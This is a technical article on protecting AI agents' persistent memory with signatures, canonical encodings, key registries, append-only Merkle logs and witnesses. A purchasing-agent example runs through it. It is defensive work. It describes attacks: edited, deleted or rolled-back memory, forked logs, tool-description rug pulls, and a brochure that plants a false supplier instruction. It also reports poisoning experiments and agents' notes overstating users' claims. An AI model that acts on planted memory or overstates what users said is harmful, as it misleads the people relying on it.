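# Integrity and attestation of persistent memory in AI agents

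## What agent memory is and the ways it can be changed

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a prompt, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result, and continues until it has finished the task. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it should take into account must be in its context window, the text it processes for a single response. That text is gone when the session ends. To keep information across sessions, the software around the model writes it to a disk or database and later puts it back into the context.

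Persistent state is everything an agent keeps between sessions that can change its later behaviour. Memory is the part of that state made of text, records and indexes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that codes 435 works, points out that a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to make the next task safe if the agent forgets everything after each task, but not if it retains state. A stored preference may fill in the details of a payment, for example, or a cached credential may outlast the permission behind it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent’s Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* calls this "executable influence". The line "always use the production database" is only text until an agent acts on it.

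### What an agent keeps and how it returns

Instruction files are the simplest case. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes plain text files named CLAUDE.md in which people write standing instructions. At launch, the agent joins the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it. It loads files from subdirectories into the context only when it opens something there. The model treats the text as guidance and may not follow it strictly. Other coding agents use a similar file called AGENTS.md.

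A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, whose main file is SKILL.md. Under the open Agent Skills format, the agent loads the name and description of every skill at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens any scripts or reference files as it needs them. The agent therefore loads the description in every session, even if it almost never reads the full instructions.

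Agents also write notes for themselves. Claude Code records users' preferences and corrections, decisions about a project, and where to look for outside information. At the start of each conversation, it loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of these notes into the context, and it opens the longer notes when it needs them. All of these are plain files that a user can edit or delete.

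When a user resumes a session, the software reloads the transcript, which is the sequence of requests, tool results and responses. If the transcript grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which may omit an instruction that the user gave only in conversation. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can remain after the conversation that would explain it has been deleted.

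Larger memory stores need a search step. Most use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and the software copies the entries nearest to the current question into the context. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), a proposal with no official standing submitted to the Internet's standards body, treats embeddings as derived data that software can rebuild from the text. Deleting an embedding therefore does not delete the text. Embeddings still matter for security because, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes, indexing determines which future questions can bring an entry back. Someone who alters only the index can therefore hide a true entry or promote a bad one.

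Checkpoints are saved copies of working state from which an agent can resume after a failure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpointing systems and sorted them by what they restore:

- Framework checkpoints hold the conversation, the progress of the workflow and the pending steps. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves one at each step of a workflow.
- Workspace checkpoints hold project files. The coding agent Cline takes one after it changes a file or runs a terminal command.
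- Machine checkpoints hold the whole file system and the memory of running processes, as in the cloud service E2B.

Restoring a checkpoint replaces the agent's current state, whereas loading a note only adds to it. The replacement can be partial. Cline, for example, lets a user restore old files while keeping the current task history, or the reverse.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they come from outside the agent. Many agents reach external services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), under which a server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs. The model reads these descriptions when it decides which tool to call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), the list may change over time, and agents may cache it. A vendor can therefore show a harmless description when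 the tool is approved and replace it later, which is called a rug pull. The specification also requires agents to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, unless the server is trusted.

Some persistent state never passes through the context. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights added beside them. Ding and colleagues describe agents that turn their experience into adapters while they work. This learning is quick to use but hard to inspect, and nobody can delete a single fact from the weights as they could delete a row from a table. Systems may also save a model's intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. Lin and colleagues cite a system, R²ECAP, that could make different decisions depending on whether it reused this saved state or recomputed it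 from the same visible text. Two agents with identical files may therefore behave differently, which is one reason engineers disagree about how much state to protect.

### An example: the approved supplier

Suppose that a company's purchasing agent keeps a file of dated entries, in which later entries override earlier ones:

1. 3 March: Buy valves from supplier A.
2. 10 June: Supplier A has lost its approval. Buy valves from supplier B.
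3. 24 June: Orders above €5,000 need the manager's consent.

Ding and colleagues describe any item of persistent state along six axes, all of which the second entry illustrates. *Authority* is what permits the entry to influence an action, here the manager's decision to switch. *Scope* is where the entry applies, in this case to valves and perhaps only for one factory. *Mutability* is whether someone can revise, replace or lock it. *Provenance* is its source, time and chain of transformations. *Recoverability* is whether the company could trace and undo the orders the entry caused if it proved wrong. *Actionability* is the kind of thing the entry is, from mere evidence to a binding commitment, and entries that lead more directly to action need stronger guarantees on the other axes. They write an item as *s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩, where *v* is the content, *τ* is a timestamp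 and the six letters between them are the axes in the order above.

Research covers the axes unevenly. Of the 435 works, 160 address mutability, 72 address authority, and only 27 offer any way to roll state back. The corpus is presented as a map, not a census, so these counts show where attention has gone more than how common each safeguard is in practice.

### Digests, encodings and signatures

Most proposals for protecting such a file rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which takes input of any length and produces a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter produces a very different digest. A sound hash function is also collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs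 with the same digest.

A digest exposes a change only if the attacker cannot replace the digest as well. If the digest is stored in the same folder as the supplier file, whoever edits the file can compute a new digest and overwrite the old one. Measurement means computing a digest of code or data and recording it where nobody can replace it without being detected.

Digests work on bytes, whereas a memory entry is a record with fields, and a program can write the same record in several ways. The forms {"item":"valves","supplier":"B"} and {"supplier":"B","item":"valves"} mean the same thing and have different digests, so merely saving the file again could look like tampering. The opposite fault is more dangerous. If a program simply runs the fields together, supplier "B" with a limit of "1200" and supplier "B1" with a limit of "200" both become "B1200", and one digest fits two different instructions.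 A canonical encoding is a rule that gives each record exactly one byte form, and a form that no other record shares. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, a protocol for checking an agent's state before each round of planning, use such an encoding to reduce everything they protect to one digest:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*C*ₜ), with *C*ₜ = ⟨*T*ₜ, *M*ₜ⟩

Here *H* is the hash function, *T*ₜ is the set of tool descriptions at step *t*, and *M*ₜ is the memory (instructions, transcript and notes) at that step.

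A public-key signature also lets a reader check who wrote the bytes. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. If the manager signs entry 2 and someone then changes B to C, a check against her public key fails, and nobody without her private key can make a new signature that passes. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each memory entry carries a signature over all its other fields, including the writer, the time and the earlier entries it drew on.

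A key registry records which public key belongs to whom. A stranger can produce a valid signature with his own key, but the verifier discards his entry because the registry doesn't list him. The registry also needs protection. Ouyang and Hou's registry refuses a second registration under an existing name, because otherwise a partly trusted host could silently replace the manager's key with an attacker's.

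Three other mechanisms build on these tools. An append-only log lets parties add entries and makes any removal or alteration detectable, usually by using a tree of digests called a Merkle tree. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that even the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or alter. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement of what code and configuration the machine is running, and a distant party can check that statement.

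### Five changes to the file

The simplest attack on the supplier file is to edit a line. Someone with access to the disk changes B to C in entry 2, and the agent sends its next order to C. Checking the file against a digest stored in a safe place exposes the edit, and so does checking the manager's signature.

Deleting entry 2 is harder to detect. Entries 1 and 3 are unchanged and their signatures are still valid, but entry 1 is now the only instruction about valves, so the agent goes back to supplier A. Checking each remaining entry doesn't reveal the deletion unless the verifier also knows that there should be three entries.

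An attacker can also restore an old copy of the file, which is called a rollback. A backup from May contains only entry 1, which was the complete and accurate record at the time. Its signature verifies and its history has no gaps. If the digest or the log is in the same storage, the attacker restores the May version of that too. Jin and colleagues study a similar attack, in which a project's AGENTS.md file first approves an outside vendor's code-review service and a later version restricts unreleased security patches to an internal one. The attacker stops the agent and restores the earlier file. A filter that looks for malicious text finds nothing, because the earlier file was legitimate.

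In a fork, two readers receive different versions of the same file. For example, the storage service gives the company's auditor the full file but gives the purchasing agent a copy that ends at entry 1. Both copies can keep growing with properly signed entries. Neither reader can detect the fork alone, so they have to compare their copies or consult a shared reference.

The last change requires no access to the file. Supplier C publishes a brochure containing the sentence "Supplier B now trades as C." The agent reads the brochure while comparing prices, summarises it, adds a fourth entry with an instruction to order from C, and signs the entry with its own registered key. Ouyang and Hou stress that a signature check cannot distinguish such an entry from a harmless summary, because the agent wrote it. A milder version can occur without an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which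 agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. In those tests, editing the notes reduced the agents' later reliance on the claim.

### What protection might mean

These cases separate five properties that are often lumped together as "protected". Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that the bytes the agent reads are the bytes that someone stored. Lin and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include whether a summary preserves the meaning and authority of its source. Authorship means that a known party wrote each entry, which rules out a well-formed fourth entry written in the manager's name by someone without her key. Complete history means that no entry is missing and that every reader receives the same sequence. Deletions and forks both violate it. Freshness means that the state is the latest version, which is no longer true after a rollback. Trustworthy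 origin means that the sources behind an entry deserve the influence they gain through it, and it is the only one of the five properties that the brochure attack violates.

A second distinction is how a change reaches memory. An out-of-band change alters stored state without going through the agent's normal write path. An in-band change enters through the agent's normal reading, summarising and writing. The edited line, the deletion, the rollback and the fork are out of band, and the brochure is in band. Jin and colleagues also count the rug pull as out of band.

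Both in-band and out-of-band changes can be legitimate, so a safeguard cannot simply forbid either. In-band writing is how an agent learns. Anthropic's documentation invites users to edit their agent's notes by hand, which is an out-of-band change that the user wants. Jin and colleagues concede that their system cannot by itself distinguish a wanted edit from tampering, so they require the user to approve the exact text before and after the change.

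These properties lead to five views of what protection requires. The first is that every entry should carry its writer's signature, so that the agent can discard entries from unknown writers. The second is that all writes should go into an append-only log that outsiders can check, which makes deletions and forks detectable. The third is that the code guarding the memory should run inside a TEE and prove this by attestation. The fourth is that the agent should check that its state is fresh before it acts, by comparing it with a reference outside its own storage. The fifth is that each entry should record its lineage, meaning the earlier entries and outside sources that shaped it, so that text from an untrusted page cannot later authorise a payment.

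The views are designed for different attackers. Signatures are meant to guard against someone who can write to the store but holds no registered key. Logs are also meant to guard against the party that keeps the records, and attested hardware against the machine's administrator. Freshness checks are for an attacker who has genuine old copies, and lineage is for one who may never touch the system and only publishes text for the agent to find. The two systems above also have different threat models. Ouyang and Hou's attacker can control a web page or a tool's output but cannot tamper with the host computer or steal its keys. Jin and colleagues' attacker can rewrite unencrypted files on the host and replace encrypted ones with old copies. A defence that stops the first attacker may therefore do nothing against the second.

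## The case for signing every memory entry

An agent's memory can hold the user's preferences, the agent's own conclusions, tool results, and messages from other agents. All of this appears as plain text in the context window, and the model cannot reliably tell a manager's decision from a line that somebody pasted into the file. Advocates of signing conclude that memory is safe to use only if each entry carries proof of who wrote it and proof that nobody has altered it since.

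The main reason to sign each memory entry separately is that the signature stays with the entry when it is copied. A reader can verify the entry in a backup or a rented database without trusting the systems that stored it. A digest of the whole file would also reveal an edit, but it couldn't show which of several writers was responsible for an entry, and it would change whenever anyone added an entry. Signatures also let the company running the agent find every entry from a particular writer, which matters if that writer proves dishonest or someone steals the writer's key.

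### What a signed entry contains

Ouyang and Hou specify such a record in full for MemLineage. The table fills it in for the supplier file's entry of 10 June.

| Field | What it holds | In this entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique ID | Assigned by the software |
| Content | The text, which the operator may encrypt | "Supplier A has lost its approval. Buy valves from supplier B." |
| Writer | A user, agent, tool or outside source | The manager |
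| Source digest | SHA-256 of the original data behind the entry | Digest of the manager's message |
| Context digest | SHA-256 of the prompt context at the time of writing | Digest of that day's conversation |
| Trust level | 0 trusted, 1 derived from trusted material, 2 derived from untrusted material, 3 external | 0 |
| Parents | Earlier entries it drew on, each with a weight for its influence | None |
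| Timestamp | Time of writing, in nanoseconds | 10 June |
| Nonce | 16 fresh bytes | Different for every entry |
| Signature | An Ed25519 signature over all the other fields | Made with the manager's private key |

Ed25519 is a widely used public-key signature scheme with 64-byte signatures. The nonce makes two entries with the same text distinct records. Someone who still has the original message and conversation can check them against the source and context digests, but a reader can't recover either from the digests. The context digest therefore loses most of its use once the software has deleted the transcript.

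Because the signature covers the trust level, an attacker who changes a 3 to a 0 invalidates the entry. But the signature doesn't make the original label correct. If the software wrongly labelled a web page as trusted when it wrote the entry, the signature covers that wrong label too.

### One write and one verified read

When the manager announces the switch to supplier B, MemLineage stores it in four steps:

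1. The software fills in the fields. It treats any entries that the agent has just retrieved as possible parents, and here there are none.
2. It encodes every field except the signature in canonical CBOR, a compact binary format.
3. It signs those bytes with the manager's private key.
4. It stores the entry and adds a digest of the identifier and signature to an append-only log.

Weeks later the agent searches its memory for "valves" and the store returns the entry. A decoder first rejects it if any field has the wrong type or length. The software then looks up the manager's public key and verifies the signature. If that fails, it drops the entry and raises an audit event. Otherwise it checks that the entry is in the log, looks up the trust level, and places the text in the prompt between markers that show the entry's identifier and trust level. The program that approves sensitive tool calls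 reads these markers directly, so it doesn't rely on the model to report which entries it used.

If an attacker changes supplier B to supplier C, the signature check fails and the agent never sees the false instruction. But it doesn't see the true one either. The entry of 3 March is again the only one it can read about valves, so it may order from supplier A. An attacker who cannot forge an entry can therefore still remove one by corrupting a single byte. This makes recording the failure as an audit event as important as dropping the entry, and someone has to act on that event.

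### Exact bytes

An ambiguous encoding does more damage to signatures than to plain digests. If the manager signs one of the two orders that are both encoded as "B1200", her signature is also valid on the other. An attacker can then attach her signature to the order she never gave, without breaking any cryptography.

Ouyang and Hou prevent this with an encoder setting that fixes the order of the fields and the form of every integer, and forbids items of open-ended length. A common alternative is to write each value's length before it. The two orders then become different strings, "1:B4:1200" and "2:B13:200".

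### Registering and replacing keys

Ouyang and Hou report that early in MemLineage's development, registering a name a second time silently overwrote the old key. They also report that there was no dedicated operation for replacing a key, so a hostile registration looked like routine maintenance. To prevent this, MemLineage now forbids registering a name twice and has a separate, explicit command for replacing keys.

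If the registry keeps only the manager's new key after a key replacement, everything she signed with the old one stops verifying. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), a protocol for authorising changes to memory, ties each signature to a signer epoch, the period in which a particular key was in force, so an old signature can remain valid under its old key. *ApertoMemory* (Ferro, 2026), a draft format for signed and encrypted memories, has the owner keep a keyring of the outside authors she currently accepts. The software checks the keyring at each read, so removing an author changes the status of everything he ever wrote.

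Epochs suit a retired key, but the keyring is better for a stolen one because the thief can backdate entries to before the theft. A rule that accepts old signatures therefore needs independent evidence of when each entry arrived.

### Signing changes as well as entries

Memory stores often keep a number beside each entry that controls how readily a search returns it. Lowering that number has almost the same effect as deleting the entry, and an attacker can do it without changing any signed data. Legitimate software also changes these numbers as the agent learns which memories help. MutMem is designed to let an outsider distinguish these legitimate changes from tampering.

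In MutMem, each memory has a weight *w* between 0.1 and 3.0, and each recorded outcome counts as +1 or −1. If *R* is the sum of the outcomes so far, the new weight under the default settings is

*w*′ = *w* · exp(0.2 · tanh *R*),

cut off at the two limits. From a weight of 1.0, one good outcome raises it to about 1.165 and one bad outcome lowers it to about 0.859. A bad outcome straight after a good one makes *R* zero, so the weight stays where it is. The software keeps the signed outcome in that case but records no change of weight. It stores weights as whole thousandths, such as 1,165, because different programs may encode fractions differently.

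Only one system identity, called the housekeeper, may authorise a change. For change number *i* to memory *m*, from weight *q*ᵢ₋₁ to *q*ᵢ, it first signs an event with its reasons. The digest of that event, *μ*ᵢ, includes the digest of the event before it. The software then computes two more digests:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*D* ‖ *m* ‖ *q*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *μ*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

*t*ᵢ = *H*(*D*′ ‖ *c* ‖ *m* ‖ *q*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *μ*ᵢ)

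Here ‖ means concatenation of byte strings, *c* is the company that owns the memory, and *D* and *D*′ are fixed labels that prevent a digest made for one purpose from being used for another. The housekeeper signs *t*ᵢ.

Since *h*ᵢ contains *h*ᵢ₋₁, altering one past change breaks every later link. An attacker could recompute those links, because computing a digest requires no secret, but could not re-sign *t*ᵢ without the housekeeper's private key. Because *t*ᵢ includes the memory and the company, the attacker also could not copy a genuine signature to another memory or company. The database rejects a second successor to the same change, which prevents competing histories, and rejects any change whose starting weight differs from the current one.

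Saidi tried seven kinds of unauthorised change, including direct edits and reused signatures, and the database rejected all of them. The verifier also detected all four kinds of tampering he tried on the stored rows. These were deliberate checks of his own system on one machine, so they show that the rules work as written, but not how well they would resist an inventive attacker.

*MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), a second paper, defines a bundle of evidence for each search, meant for an outsider who doesn't trust the database at all. The bundle must contain exactly 13 + 5*r* objects for *r* results. Five results need 38 objects, and the verifier rejects a bundle with 37 before checking any signatures. Two verifiers, written in different programming languages, gave the same verdict in all 72 test cases and the same main reason for each rejection. The verifier must get the fingerprint of the master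 key from somewhere other than the bundle, since an attacker could otherwise supply forged evidence with a matching key. No outside team has yet repeated the experiments.

### Taking memory to another vendor

The case for portable proof is clearest when an agent moves. Suppose that the purchasing company changes vendors and wants the new agent to start with the old one's memory. Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, proposes a common file format in which each entry's identifier is the digest of its own contents. A summary that draws on the June entry lists that identifier as a parent, so any alteration to the entry also breaks the link from the summary. The importing agent makes three checks:

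1. It recomputes the identifier of every entry.
2. It confirms that every listed parent is present and that no entry is its own ancestor.
3. It computes one digest over the whole collection and verifies the exporting operator's signature on it.

The third check, the signature, provides most of the security, because anyone can edit an entry and still pass the first two by recalculating all the identifiers that depend on it. Deleting an entry leaves a missing parent only if other entries cite it, so only the signature reveals the deletion of an uncited entry.

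A single signature over the collection detects missing entries, which separate signatures cannot do. However, the importer loses proof of who wrote each entry, because the manager's decision and the agent's guesses arrive under the same operator's signature. The operator must also sign again after every change and for every subset it shares. The importer stops at the first failed check, whereas MemLineage drops the bad entry and continues. Stopping avoids the silent return to supplier A, but one damaged entry can then block the whole import.

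Ravindran tested the format in a pilot with Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The transfers scored 0.83 to 0.92 on a measure that compares the new agent's task success with the old agent's, against 0.28 to 0.45 without any memory. But the new model may not receive exactly what the operator signed, because the importer ranks entries by relevance, keeps the highest-scoring ones word for word, summarises the middle group and drops the rest. It also replaces phrases that look like injected commands.

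### From the store to the prompt

A signed entry passes through two unsigned steps before it reaches the model: the search that selects entries and the software that turns them into a prompt. MemLineage's record has no field for an embedding, so someone who alters the index can still keep the search from returning the June entry without invalidating its signature.

A store could also sign the embedding, together with the digest of its text and the name and version of the model that produced it. Infantado and Leroux's draft architecture requires part of this. Every embedding must refer to a description of the model, its revision, the preprocessing and the measure of distance, but neither the embedding nor the description needs a digest or signature. Signing embeddings is impractical in one respect: their last digits may differ when they are rebuilt on other hardware, so each rebuild would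 need a new signature. Since the text is authoritative in their scheme, an operator who doubts an index can instead discard it and rebuild it from signed entries.

The same draft's versioning rules fit well with signing. Every change to an entry creates a new version that nobody may overwrite, and an update fails if it starts from an outdated version. Each version must name its origin and the responsible actor. But signatures and digests are optional, and the draft prescribes no algorithm, so a system can comply fully without proving anything cryptographically.

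*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) deals with the second step. Its projection is the exact bytes the software produces for the model. The software signs a record containing digests of the search request, the selection policy, the set of accepted keys, each stored entry, each piece of text made from an entry, and the complete projection. It also counts the entries it left out, by reason.

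If the agent orders from supplier A in July, an auditor with the stored entries and the projection can check whether the software supplied the June entry. If it didn't, and the record counts one omission for lack of space, the auditor learns that an eligible entry didn't fit, but not which one. The draft leaves out the identifiers of omitted entries so that the record doesn't reveal what else is in the memory. Even a complete record doesn't prove that the model received the text or acted on it, and the format has mandatory fields that state this.

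The two teams behind the draft tested it by building separate implementations, which produced identical bytes for a fixed example. The exercise also revealed that, despite the teams' care and cooperation, the specification had left the exact bytes ambiguous for the list of accepted keys and the wrapping around each memory.

These proposals are not standards. The standards body's page lists Ferro and Schrock's document as an individual draft with no publication stream. It was last updated on 4 August 2026 and expires on 4 February 2027 unless they renew it. Infantado and Leroux's memory architecture is an independent submission that expires on 20 January 2027.

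### What signing costs

In Ouyang and Hou's measurements on a single processor core, making a signature took a median of 27.5 microseconds and verifying one took 80.8. A complete write took 214 microseconds, most of it bookkeeping. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took 718 microseconds, less than one per cent of the time for a fast model call of 100 milliseconds. Verification time grows with the number of entries, so checking 10,000 at each startup would take most of a second, which is a reason to check entries as the agent retrieves them instead.

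MutMem's changes are slower, with a median of 4.9 milliseconds over 20 trials, because that figure covers the whole database transaction. Each change adds about 966 bytes before indexes, so a million changes would take up roughly a gigabyte, and the system never deletes them in normal operation. Neither set of figures suggests that speed is a good reason to leave memory unsigned. Managing the keys is probably the larger burden, and these measurements don't include it.

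### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone with the key approved certain bytes. It doesn't show that the manager was right about supplier B, and it may not even show that she read the entry. MemLineage lets the host computer hold keys for users and agents. In one of Ouyang and Hou's own test scenarios, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document and stores the summary under the user's key. The signature is valid even though the user wrote none of the text.

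A valid signature also doesn't mean that an entry is current. The file restored from May still passes verification. Signing an expiry date into each entry would help only if the writer knew in advance when the entry would lapse, and the manager could not have known in March that supplier A would lose its approval in June. Even then, under Infantado and Leroux's rules, an entry past its expiry date isn't retired until someone explicitly changes its status.

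The most serious gap in signing is that it does not stop planted material. Ferro and Schrock warn that a signed record in their own format "can preserve poisoned content with high integrity." Saidi gave MutMem 500 attacker-written passages, five for each of 100 questions, and the system stored all of them with verified origins. When MutMem ignored its warning labels, at least one planted passage was among the top five search results for 94 questions, and the agent answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly. When it used the labels, no planted passage reached the top five and accuracy rose to 65 per cent. The labels came from a detector that looks for passages from one session with the same unusual opening, and Saidi had tuned it on these same attacks. The detector recognised the attack, while the signatures protected its labels from tampering.

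## The case for append-only logs and registries

When a company rents storage for its purchasing agent's memory, signatures stop the storage provider from forging entries but not from deleting them. If the provider deletes a manager's signed entry, everything left in the file still verifies. The company can delete entries too, and may have a motive to do so after its agent has placed an expensive order. Advocates of logging accept that whoever holds the data can alter it, but they want every alteration to leave evidence that someone else holds.

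An append-only log makes tampering detectable if one honest outsider keeps a 32-byte digest of the history. The outsider need not read the memory itself. Preventing tampering is harder, because the operator must keep attackers and dishonest staff out of every machine that stores the memory. An operator who knows that outsiders hold such digests also has a reason not to cheat, since its own signed records could prove the fraud.

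### From a chain to a tree

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes entry 2 of the supplier file, the digest in entry 3 no longer matches the entry before it. However, an attacker can still change the newest entry, since no later entry contains its digest, or rewrite everything after an altered entry so that the digests match again. Both attacks change the digest of the last entry, so an outsider who has kept that digest can detect them.

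Chains are slow to check. To prove that entry 1 belongs to a history of a million entries, the operator has to hand over every later record. A Merkle tree makes the proof short. Suppose that the supplier file has grown to eight entries. The software computes a digest of each entry, called a leaf, and then combines neighbouring digests in pairs until only one remains, the root:

```
                   R8
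           E                 F
       A       B         C       D
     L1  L2  L3  L4    L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Most such logs compute the leaf for entry *i* as *L*ᵢ = *H*(0x00 ‖ entry *i*) and every digest above the leaves as *H*(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). So *A* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), and *R*₈ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *E* ‖ *F*). The leading bytes keep leaves distinct from the digests above them. Without those bytes, an attacker could present *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂ as a genuine entry, because its digest would be *A*.

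An inclusion proof shows that an entry lies under a particular root. For the manager's entry 2, the operator sends the entry and three digests: *L*₁, *B* and *F*. An auditor who already holds *R*₈ then computes:

1. *L*₂ from the text of the entry
2. *A* from *L*₁ and *L*₂
3. *E* from *A* and *B*
4. the root from *E* and *F*

If the result equals *R*₈, the entry is in the log. If the operator has changed supplier B to supplier C, *L*₂ changes, and so does every digest computed from it. The three digests total 96 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other seven entries.

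A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the whole of an earlier one. Suppose the company adds entries 9 and 10. The new leaves combine into *G* = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₉ ‖ *L*₁₀), and the new root is *R*₁₀ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *R*₈ ‖ *G*). The operator sends only *G*. The auditor combines it with the old root, *R*₈, and compares the result with *R*₁₀. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first eight entries, the two would not match.

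The proof is this short because eight is a power of two. An auditor whose last root covered six entries, *R*₆ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *E* ‖ *C*), needs the three digests *C*, *D* and *E* to check the move to eight. The auditor rebuilds *R*₆ from *E* and *C*, which shows that these digests belong to the old log, and then adds *D* to rebuild *R*₈.

| Entries in the log | Digests in an inclusion proof | Size |
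|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |

Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof. The figures for 1,000 and 10,000 entries match the measured proof sizes that *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports for a log of AI agents' actions.

### From audit logs to public logs

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described an audit log for a computer that an attacker might later take over. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and erases the old one. An intruder can't derive earlier keys from the current one, so he can't alter earlier entries without detection, but he can forge new entries from then on. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their log of agents' actions.

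Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed their 2009 tamper-evident log to work even if the log keeper is dishonest. Auditors repeatedly demand proof that the latest version of the log's hash tree contains everything in the earlier versions. Zhang cites their result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes.

Certificate Transparency applies the idea to the web. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site, and hundreds of organisations can issue one. If one of them issues a false certificate for a bank, the bank may never see it. Certificate Transparency, which the internet standards body IETF published as RFC 6962 in 2013, has issuers submit certificates to public logs. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that lack such promises. The bank can watch the logs for certificates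 that it never requested. A 2021 successor, RFC 9162, allows other hash functions and changes the data formats but keeps the same kind of tree. The agent systems discussed here follow the 2013 rules or a close variant.

### Forks, witnesses and monitors

Even with a Merkle tree, the operator can fork the log by keeping one tree for the company's auditor and another for the purchasing agent, and signing both roots. Each tree passes its own inclusion and consistency checks as long as the operator keeps the two audiences apart.

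The audiences discover the fork when they compare roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct, and the operator can't blame a forger without admitting that it has lost control of its signing key. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the audiences ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce.

Independent parties called witnesses do this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last root it approved and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Suppose readers accept a root only if four of five named witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does this, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three of the five. However, the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. Ledgers built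 on trusted hardware, such as A2M and Nimble, instead try to make it impossible for a server to sign two conflicting histories.

Monitors, not witnesses, read a log's entries and look for ones that should not be there. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it is well placed to monitor a certificate log. An agent's memory is harder to monitor because it is private and the agent wrote most of it. A manager could spot a forged decision in her own name, but she can't easily tell which of a thousand summaries the agent should not have written. Outsiders can therefore readily check that there is one history, but it is mostly up to the company that owns the memory to check its contents.

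### Logs of agents' memory and actions

MemLineage logs a digest for each signed entry as a leaf of a Merkle tree. It records a root when the host computer starts and a new checkpoint after every set number of entries. At each retrieval, it checks an inclusion proof for the entry against the latest root and drops any entry that fails.

This check blocks entries that someone added to the database without logging them, but it does not detect when a logged entry is deleted. If someone removes the June entry from the database, its leaf stays in the log, but the software checks only the entries a search returns, so the deletion goes unnoticed until an auditor compares the database with the log. Ouyang and Hou also assume that the host computer and the starting root can be trusted. Their log therefore offers little protection against the company that runs the agent unless an outsider keeps copies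 of the roots.

In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people who run AI agents on their own computers, where no outside provider keeps a log, are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents do. His program, PunkGo, checks each action that an agent submits, records it in a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. It records a change to a memory file like any other action, with a digest of the new content.

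In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then altered the third directly in the database. The altered record's recomputed digest no longer matched the leaf, and the inclusion proof failed. In another test, an agent submitted 15 permitted actions and five forbidden ones, and the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. An auditor therefore finds no trace of refused attempts by default, even though they might have been the first sign of an attack.

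Recording a change took a median of about 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled roughly 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, slow for something so small, because the program first loads every digest in the log. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries and found the test impractical. The slowness is a fault of the implementation, since other software can produce such proofs by reading only the digests it needs.

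PunkGo has two larger limits. First, someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the database and build a new tree. Zhang excludes this attacker from his threat model. He notes that detecting a fork takes at least two parties who compare roots, so a user with one computer would have to publish roots somewhere else. PunkGo exports them in a suitable format but doesn't yet publish them. Second, PunkGo records what an agent reports without checking that the action took place, just as a certificate log records certificates without checking that they are correct.

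### Publishing roots on a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their Agent Flight Recorder for disputes between organisations that trust neither each other nor a common log operator. Each event records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had retrieved, the versions of its software, and any agent that delegated the task. Because the source records include digests of the retrieved content, an investigator could establish whether the June entry was among the content the agent retrieved for a July order, provided that the recorder had captured the retrieval.

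The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, it computes

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

and publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. No event content goes there. Because each published digest depends on the one before it, a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

The team tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attempts that each design detected.

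| Change | Chain only | Chain and trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
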